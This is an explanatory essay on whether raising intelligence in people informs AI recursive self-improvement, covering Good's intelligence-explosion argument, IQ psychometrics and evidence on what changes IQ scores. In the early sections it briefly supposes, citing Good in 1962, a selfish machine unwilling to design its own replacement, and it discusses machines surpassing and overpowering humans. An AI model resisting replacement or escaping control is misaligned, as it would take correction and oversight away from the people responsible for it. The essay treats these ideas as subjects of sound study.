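# Comparing machine and human intelligence, and what raising human IQ says about AI self-improvement

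## The argument from human intelligence to machine self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until machines far exceed human ability. One of the oldest questions about artificial intelligence is whether recursive self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. People have mostly approached it by asking how clever people differ from others, how human intelligence arose, and whether anyone can become more intelligent on purpose.

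The best-known form of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

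Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1951 text in which Turing suggested that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good's 1965 passage describes only a single step, from one machine to a better one, and leaves unstated that the step must repeat for an explosion to occur. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, writes out the implied sequence, in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor.

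Much of this reasoning is based on human intelligence. Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", assuming that people can be ranked by cleverness and that a machine could rank above them all. He also expected that its builders would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

Three years earlier, he had drawn more openly on human intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to explode at that point, by which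 he meant that it would progress far faster than any science had before.

He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, the main hope for explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women", though the ceiling might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem. He thought there was probably no ceiling. The essay thus treats better machines and better-bred people as alternative ways to increase intelligence, either of which would speed up the sciences. His guess for the date was 1978. By 1965 Good was more cautious, and called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

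### What the terms cover

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to describe very different situations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term whether people still do almost all of the research or AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains keep accelerating or soon fizzle out. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was for Iron Age smiths and railways were for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. The employee knows of no historical case of strong recursion.

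In November 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure properly. *Iron Makes Iron* treats the report as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and human researchers and managers probably still do most of the specifying.

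Some definitions of the intelligence explosion concern the capability of machines, and others concern the pace of technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as human-level AI leading, fairly rapidly, to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, about 53% of respondents gave at least even odds to a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 2025). Because the survey's description is about the pace of technology, it could be met without anyone having measured a machine's intelligence.

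### Unit, ladder and model of change

Comparisons between machines and human minds come in three sorts, and people slide easily from one to another.

Sometimes the comparison with human intelligence only provides a unit of measurement. An IQ is a test score that shows how a person ranks among people of the same age. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread in a population) of 15, so an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average. According to *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, about 1 person in 6 has an IQ above 115, 1 in 40 above 130 and 1 in 750 above 145.

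An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on data. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, but a benchmark percentage means little to an outsider. IQ is more familiar, which explains the appeal of TrackingAI, a website that gives IQ tests to AI models. In July 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 136 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). The site used unpublished questions to reduce the chance that a model had met them in training. A score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the human mean, higher than about 99 people in 100. ETtoday's reporter added that such a score does not fully represent a model's factual accuracy, tool use or planning over long tasks.

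Other writers use the unit without giving an IQ test. The LessWrong post counts how many young Americans clear each stage of the country's mathematics competitions and converts that rarity into a "Math-IQ equivalent" for the first AI to do the same. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, "with big error bars", that each tenfold increase in effective compute (the computation used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods) corresponds to roughly one human standard deviation. The estimate is partly based on exams where the spread of human scores is known. OpenAI's GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better on them than its GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. These figures place an AI's performance within the human distribution but don't explain what produced it.

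A ladder of intelligence is a stronger claim, because it puts whole minds of different kinds in one ascending order, such as a chimpanzee, an average person, the mathematician John von Neumann, and then a machine. Good's lizard, baby and Newton are an early example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and find it in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), AI climbs from below the human baseline to parity with it, then to parity with all of humanity combined, and on to "strong superintelligence". They point out that predictions of explosive growth can depend on such an ordering. Intelligence itself can grow exponentially only if it can be measured on a single scale.

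The gaps between levels of intelligence matter as much as their order. Good placed the baby and the baby Newton close together, with the lizard far below them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the differences between people could be tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. If the levels are spaced like that, a machine that reached average human intelligence would need to improve only a little more to surpass a genius.

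Finally, raising an AI's ability can be compared to raising a person's IQ. *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* quotes a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that uses IQ as both a unit and a model of change: "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ". He called it a "vibe" and said that it was not scientifically accurate. The remark describes AI progress as if one person were rising through the population's IQ ranking, although each new model is a separate product. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* goes further, explaining recursive self-improvement by saying that an AI that becomes 10% smarter becomes, in theory, 10% faster at making itself smarter.

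It is unclear which human process corresponds to machine self-improvement. A person may study, parents may have cleverer children, or a civilisation may accumulate knowledge over generations. Machine self-improvement could also take more than one form. Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Designing a replacement resembles having a child, while growing larger is more like a person gaining extra brain tissue.

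A writer can accept one of these comparisons and reject another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, grant that language models score above the human average on IQ tests but deny that all kinds of minds can be ranked on a single scale.

### Four premises

Put together, the comparisons yield an argument with four premises:

1. Intelligence is one quantity, of which a mind has more or less.
2. Machines have the same quantity that people have.
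3. Deliberate work can raise it.
4. More of it makes raising it further easier.

In psychology, the closest candidate for the quantity in premise 1 is the general factor, a single statistical dimension that summarises what a set of correlated mental tests share. Without such a quantity, a claim that one mind is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks. Premise 2 applies the same quantity to machines. People assume this premise when they hear that a model has an IQ of 136 and expect from it what they would expect from a person with that score.

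Premise 3 concerns the quantity itself. A higher test score may not reflect a rise in it, since a pupil who has seen the questions beforehand also scores higher. The premise has a human version, about schooling, training or Good's selective breeding, and a machine version, about the work of AI researchers. Evidence for one version does not automatically support the other.

Premise 4 separates an explosion from ordinary progress. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that machines that had made themselves smarter "would spot still further opportunities for improvement". Yudkowsky later calls this process "cognitive reinvestment", by analogy with an investor who reinvests returns. The premise can fail even if the other three hold, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability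 to find them. The results of growth equations for AI depend largely on which of these effects is stronger.

Another version of the argument avoids measuring intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI already does research as well as a person and only its computational efficiency improves. The same computers can then run more and more equally capable artificial researchers. The paper classes the result as a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

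### The human case on both sides

The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, describes belief in a rapid takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. Those who hold this belief often argue from the example of humans. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that humanity's collective cognitive power far exceeds that of other animals, and that this explains why people have largely been able to impose their will on the world. On this argument, if a difference in intelligence gave humans that power, a larger difference could give it to machines.

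Sceptics look at individual people and reach the opposite conclusion. The most intelligent people in history have not always been the most powerful, since personality, circumstance and luck also count. No single person has created a being superior to themselves, and sceptics think superintelligence would take a whole civilisation, with its books, mathematics and scientific method. *Iron Makes Iron* similarly argues that people are not capable of strong recursion, because each generation adds to the knowledge that the next one starts from, but parents do not engineer better brains for their children. The AI researcher François Chollet and Yudkowsky have debated much the same question at length.

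Hastings-Woodhouse replies to the sceptics that differences in intelligence between people may be too small to show what a much larger difference would do. Against the claim that a civilisation is needed, she cites the game of Go, which people developed over many generations and which DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play at a superhuman level in days by playing against itself. A sceptic can reply that research, unlike Go, lacks fixed rules and a clear winner.

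The disagreement rests on the question of why people are not more intelligent, which Good discussed in a note to his 1962 essay. Perhaps a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, runs into problems of organisation it cannot overcome, just as a business or a country can grow too large. Or perhaps the limits are bodily, since neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make the body top-heavy. Good preferred the bodily explanation. A limit of organisation could also hold back a machine, but a machine would not be limited by the size of head a body can support.

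## What an IQ score measures in people

The main support for the premise that intelligence is one quantity is a finding from 1904. The British psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to know whether children who were strong in one ability tended to be strong in others that were apparently unrelated. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he took the boys' examination ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics and adjusted them for age. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means one gives no information about the other.

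All 15 correlations were positive. Classics correlated with French at 0.83 and with mathematics at 0.70. Even pitch and mathematics correlated at 0.45, and the lowest correlation, between pitch and music, was 0.40. Spearman also noticed a regular order, which he called a hierarchy. Classics usually had the highest correlation with any other activity, followed by French, English and mathematics. One would expect this order if every activity depended on a single common ability, some more heavily than others.

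Measurement errors weaken correlations, so Spearman corrected for them by dividing the correlation between two abilities by a figure for how well repeated measurements of each ability agreed. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the correction raised this to the expected 1.00. For 24 village children, the same correction put the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination at 1.01, above the maximum possible value of 1. After averaging in other estimates, he concluded that the two were the same thing.

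Twenty-four children are too few to support such an exact conclusion, and Spearman himself wanted "a much vaster corroborative basis" for his theory. Later research has provided one, at least for the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, which psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which looked for the same pattern in AI, puts the average correlation between mental tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50.

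### Extracting the general factor

The general factor, or g, summarises what correlated tests share. Suppose, for example, that many people take four tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The correlations form a four-by-four table, with 1 where a test is correlated with itself and 0.5 everywhere else.

Principal component analysis, a common way to summarise such a table, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between people. The four tests are interchangeable here, so they all get the same weight. Multiplying the table by four weights of 1 gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 in every row. Every weight is therefore scaled by 2.5, which is the table's first eigenvalue. Each test contributes one unit of variance, for a total of four, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the variance. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each.

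Some of that 62.5% is variation specific to individual tests. Factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variance the tests share. It gives each test a correlation of about 0.71 with the common factor, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the observed correlation of 0.5 between tests, and the factor then accounts for 50% of the variance. The two methods converge as the number of tests grows. With ten tests, the first component accounts for 55%. According to Ilić and Gignac, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in real human data.

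An IQ test adds up a person's results on several subtests. In the example, the plain sum of the four tests would correlate with the common factor at 0.89, and a sum of ten such tests at 0.95. An IQ is therefore a fairly good estimate of a person's standing on g. The choice of tests matters less than one might expect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

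However, g describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, test scores would not correlate and there would be no general factor, however clever everyone was. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) warns against inferring a mechanism from such differences. For example, we learn almost nothing about how people play chess from the fact that those who train more play better. Similarly, a single factor in test scores does not imply that the brain has a single module for general intelligence.

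### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman's own figures showed that g could not explain everything his tests had in common. His two Latin exercises shared something beyond general ability, as did his two French ones. What the Latin pair shared overlapped by only 74% with what the French pair shared.

Most psychologists now describe this structure with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels. Narrow skills are at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities are in the middle, and g is at the top. A broad ability summarises what a group of similar tests share beyond g. Ilić and Gignac name seven that researchers study most:

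| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | Completing a pattern of shapes (Raven's matrices) |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Knowledge acquired from one's culture | Defining words |
| Short-term memory | Holding a little information in mind for up to a minute | Repeating a string of digits |
| Visual processing | Analysing and manipulating images | Rotating a shape mentally |
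| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical facts and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed | Doing simple mental operations quickly | Telling apart two briefly shown images |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | Reading comprehension |

Two people with the same IQ can have different strengths, one in vocabulary and the other in mental rotation. The hierarchy also separates fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge, while a single IQ score combines them.

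### Rival explanations of the general factor

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g would be a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all the tests.

Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Several poor thermometers rise and fall together because the same temperature acts on them all. An economic index summarises many correlated figures, but it does not make any company prosper. The question is whether g causes people's test scores, as temperature causes the thermometer readings, or only summarises them, as the index does.

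Spearman came to favour the view that g has a single cause. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought g tapped into "mental energy". Later candidates for the cause include the speed or efficiency of the nervous system and a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. The main objection is that psychologists still do not agree on the cause after a century of research. Even so, a single cause would explain the positive manifold very simply, and would also explain why such different tests give nearly the same g.

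The oldest alternative is the sampling model, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small elements, that a person's strength in one is independent of their strength in another, and that each test draws on some of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test score is the sum of a person's strengths in a random 500, any two tests will share about 250 elements. When the elements have equal variance, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the number in each test, which here is about 250/500, or 0.5.

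Four such tests give the same table of correlations as before, so the first component again has an eigenvalue of 2.5 and explains 62.5% of the variance. The only elements that influence all four tests are the few that happen to fall into every sample.

The model also reproduces Spearman's hierarchy. If one test draws on a fraction *p* of the elements and another on a fraction *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*. In a model with one common cause, the correlation is likewise the product of two numbers, one for each test. A test that draws on more elements therefore looks like one that depends more heavily on g. Spearman's 1904 wording was compatible with this, since he attributed the correlations to a common "Function (or group of Functions)".

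Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of g, raised three objections to sampling. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to g, even though they should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks but often correlate only modestly, while some tasks that seem unrelated correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas sampling predicts general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind these objections are robust.

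Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, is a modern theory related to Thomson's model. It distinguishes general executive processes, such as controlling attention and updating working memory, from processes that serve only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Every kind of test requires some executive processes. A person can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another. Someone who manages the executive part of a word puzzle only half the time will solve at most half the puzzles, however large their vocabulary, and the same weakness will limit them on puzzles with shapes.

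This bottleneck produces positive correlations without a single general ability. It also helps explain why reasoning tests, which demand a lot of attention, are so closely related to g. However, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the exact nature of the executive processes central to the theory remains unclear.

Mutualism explains the correlations by how abilities develop. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed it in 2006, borrowing the mathematics from models of species that help each other to grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, for instance, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. Their equation for the growth of an ability *x*ᵢ is:

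d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The number *a*ᵢ sets the growth rate. The second term adds the effect of every other ability *x*ⱼ, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of that effect. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, that is, when each ability has reached its own limit plus what the other abilities contribute.

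The important assumption is that a person's limits are unrelated, so someone with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning. The finished abilities still correlate. With four abilities whose limits vary equally, a strength of only 0.16 for every interaction produces correlations of 0.5, which give the familiar eigenvalue of 2.5. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equal interactions predicts exactly the same table of correlations as a model with one common factor.

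Test scores from a single date therefore cannot decide between these explanations, but scores from the same people over time can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, retesting 566 of them after about a year and a half. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either a general factor or investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge does not help them reason. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

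This is good evidence that abilities help each other grow. It does not show that this effect accounts for most of the positive manifold, because both studies covered only two abilities and neither intervened to change one of them. Gilles Gignac has objected that g is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that correlations are weak in small children and strengthen as they get older. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a common cause, sampling and mutualism could all contribute to the positive manifold.

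The explanations differ in what they imply about raising intelligence. If there is a single cause, anything that strengthens it improves every ability, while practice that doesn't affect it improves only what the person practises. In the sampling example, strengthening every element behind one test would raise scores on another by half as much. In the mutualism example, raising the limit on one ability by 10 points would raise that ability by about 11 points and each of the other three by about 3. A person's g would rise in all three cases, but only in the first would the rise come from an increase in a single underlying quantity.

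### What IQ predicts

Spearman hoped that measuring general intelligence (g) would settle arguments about whether high marks in Greek syntax showed that a man could command troops. An IQ score can help predict outcomes whatever explains g, because an index can predict well without causing what it predicts.

*Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* describes earlier work on two American datasets in which the general factor, g, accounted for much of ability tests' power to predict high-school grades. Specific abilities often added little, though mathematical knowledge improved the predictions in both datasets. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and hard-working, also predicts academic results.

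The evidence on work is more disputed. Psychologists measure a test's validity by correlating its scores with job performance, which usually means a supervisor's rating. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that faults in the data had lowered these figures, and their corrections roughly doubled the correlations. Their 1998 estimate of 0.51 became the standard one.

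They made two main corrections. One allows for error in supervisors' ratings, which weakens a correlation as Spearman described. The other allows for range restriction. Employers do not hire everyone who applies, so the employees in a study may differ less in ability than the applicants did, and a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation.

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the correction for range restriction had been much too large. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by 67%. But most studies test people who already have the job, and the employer probably chose them another way, such as by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if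 the other method correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the spread normally stays above 90%, so there is little to correct. Earlier researchers had taken their correction from the minority of studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the others.

They then rebuilt the estimate for cognitive ability. Two sets of studies of an American government test battery had average correlations of 0.25 and 0.21, which rose to 0.32 and 0.27 after correction for errors in the ratings. European and British studies gave 0.40 and 0.28 after the same correction. The average, weighted by sample size, was 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had a higher correlation of 0.42. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covered 153 samples from studies done this century, with 40,740 people, and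 found lower correlations for cognitive ability, 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers is also the better performer 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.51, 60% when it is 0.31 and 57% when it is 0.22. Choosing between them by coin toss would identify the better performer 50% of the time.

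Several psychologists have rejected the revision. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that employers have long used ability tests, so many of the employees studied may well have been hired partly on a similar test. It also criticises Sackett and colleagues for ignoring job complexity. Before the dispute, Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued that the usual corrections were too small and that earlier analyses had underestimated the correlation by about 25%. Sackett's team answered one group of critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. It supports correcting for range restriction when researchers have the necessary information, but the original studies often do not record how employers chose staff.

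Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare the employees with. Hunter compared them with the whole workforce, who probably differ from each other more than the applicants for any one job do. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) traced part of the overestimate to using national norms instead of recent local applicants. This supports Sackett and colleagues on the direction of the error, but it does not show that the right correction is zero. The dispute continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports using such tests in hiring and admissions.

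In all of these estimates, people with higher IQs do better at work on average. But a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about 26% of the variation in performance, and one of 0.22 for about 5%. These averages across ordinary jobs also don't show how much extra ability helps people who are already very able.

### A rank turned into points

An IQ score is based on a person's rank among people of the same age, rather than on an amount of something, as height is. The test's publisher first gives it to a large sample of people, then compares each new test-taker's raw score with the scores of people the same age. Someone who scores higher than 84% of them is one standard deviation above the mean on a bell curve, which corresponds to an IQ of 115. The publisher sets the mean at 100 and makes the scores fit a bell curve, so neither the mean nor the shape of the curve is a discovery about intelligence.

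Measurement scales differ in how much their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one object can be twice as long as another.

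IQ is strictly an ordinal scale, which means it ranks people without measuring how far apart they are in intelligence. Psychologists nevertheless often average IQs as if it were an interval scale, on which every point is the same amount of intelligence. If everyone had some true amount of intelligence and we squared each amount, everyone would keep the same rank and therefore the same IQ, but the gaps between people would change. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34 in every 100 people, and going from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2 in every 100, but we can't tell from these figures which step needs the greater increase in ability.

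A rank also cannot show whether everybody has improved. A child whose IQ stays at 100 from age 8 to 18 has learned a great deal, but so have the other children. If every adult became much better at reasoning, a test with new norms would still put the average at 100.

The Financial Express explanation, in which an AI becomes 10% smarter, needs a ratio scale. IQ is not one, so an IQ of 110 does not mean 10% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. Altman's remark about moving one standard deviation a year makes sense as a change of rank among people, but it does not imply equal gains in ability each year.

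### Extreme IQs

Because IQs follow a bell curve by design, anyone can calculate how rare a given score should be:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | About 11 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | About 8 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | About 0.1 |
| 300 | 13.33 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | None |

No test can verify the higher figures. In a sample of 2,000 people, the best performer is 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Scores above that depend on assuming that the bell curve continues in the same way. Test publishers compare people of the same age, so the relevant sample is usually smaller and the limit lower. If a person answers every question correctly, the result shows only that they are at least that good.

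Some famous IQs of around 200 come from an older formula, which divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A four-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old scored 200. The formula does not work for adults, because test performance does not keep rising with age. The rarities in the table do not apply to scores from this formula.

An IQ of 200 would mean ranking first in a population about ten times the size of the world's. An IQ of 300 would mean ranking first among 10⁴⁰ people, and no population that large has ever existed or could supply the norms for a test. Nobody can say which problems a person with an IQ of 300 would solve that a person with an IQ of 200 could not. Similarly, if a machine outscores every human on a test, IQ can't express how far above them it is.

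## What raises and lowers IQ scores

A person's IQ rises only when they improve more than other people their age. To find out what causes a rise, researchers compare people who had a particular experience with similar people who did not, and express the difference in IQ points. It is hard to make sure that the two groups really are similar. For instance, people who stay in education longer have higher IQs, but this could be because schooling raises scores or because high scorers tend to stay in education.

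### Schooling

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 28 studies, covering 615,812 people, that tried to separate these two explanations. The studies used three designs:

| Design | Who the researchers compared | People | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | People with the same score in youth who then had more or less education | 51,645 | 1.2 |
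| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who did not | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| School-entry date | Children of nearly the same age in adjacent school years | 107,204 | 5.2 |

The changes in the law give the most convincing evidence, because governments rather than pupils decided who stayed on. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that compared the scores of over 100,000 men who took a test for military service at 19, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of school. But such laws only affect pupils who would otherwise have left early, so the result may not apply to someone who was going to university anyway.

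The school-entry figure is the largest and probably the least applicable to adults. Schools admit children by date of birth, so a child born just before the cutoff starts a year earlier than one born just after it. Researchers tested these children at about age 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed them into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

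Studies that use an earlier score have a different problem, which is that the earlier score contains measurement error. Suppose two teenagers both score 110, one of them partly by luck. The other has the higher true level, is more likely to go to university and would probably score higher in middle age even if university had no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* corrected for this kind of error in data on higher education, and the apparent benefit shrank. The estimate of 1.2 points per year is therefore probably too high.

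The gains from compulsory schooling seem to last. In the studies of changes in the law, people tested at age 18 had gained an estimated 1.7 points per extra year of schooling, and those tested at 71 had gained 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance. When Ritchie and Tucker-Drob adjusted for disappointing results that researchers may have left unpublished, their estimates fell somewhat, to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points, but were still clearly above zero. They call education the most consistent and durable method yet found for raising intelligence, by which they mean scores on cognitive tests.

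Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the IQ gains from each year of education add up, and they suspected that the benefit of each further year eventually levels off. Multiplying the annual gain by the number of years, which would give 20 or 30 points for a long education, may therefore overstate the total.

### Lead and iodine

Some influences lower IQ by harming the developing brain. Lead is the best-measured example. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia from birth or infancy. The researchers measured the lead in each child's blood and tested the child's IQ between about 5 and 10 years of age. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, birth weight and the quality of the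 home environment.

An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 6.9 IQ points, with a margin of error from 4.2 to 9.4. More than half of the loss, 3.9 points, occurred between 2.4 and 10 micrograms, with another 1.9 points lost between 10 and 20 and 1.1 between 20 and 30. In the fitted curve, each doubling of blood lead is associated with a loss of about 1.9 points, whatever the starting level. The researchers found no safe threshold. They later corrected the paper, so these original figures are best treated as approximate.

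Researchers cannot ethically expose children to lead at random, so other factors may explain some of the link between lead and IQ. Ernhart (2006), who had worked on one of the seven studies, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* to the use of blood lead measured close to the IQ test. She thought this measure might predict IQ best because it also reflected home circumstances that the analysis had not fully controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that the collaborators had agreed in advance to use whichever measure predicted IQ most strongly, and that other studies also supported using recent or lifetime exposure. Agreeing in advance helps prevent researchers from choosing a measure to suit the result, but it does not rule out the influence of home circumstances.

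The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a baby's brain requires for normal development. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can cause permanent intellectual disability in the child, and adding iodine to table salt is a cheap way to prevent it. This helps populations whose diet lacks iodine, but it gives no reason to expect that extra iodine would raise the IQ of a child whose mother already had enough.

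### Adoption and early programmes

Adoption changes almost everything about a child's surroundings at once. *Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability* (Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2015) used Swedish registers to find 436 sets of full brothers in which the biological parents raised at least one brother and an adoptive family raised another. It compared the brothers' IQs at military conscription, when they were 18 to 20. The median age at adoption was six months, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

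The brothers who stayed at home had an average IQ of 92.0, and those who grew up in adoptive families averaged 96.9. After allowing for how many brothers each family contributed, the adopted brothers' advantage was 4.4 points. In 2,341 sets of half-brothers, it was 3.2 points.

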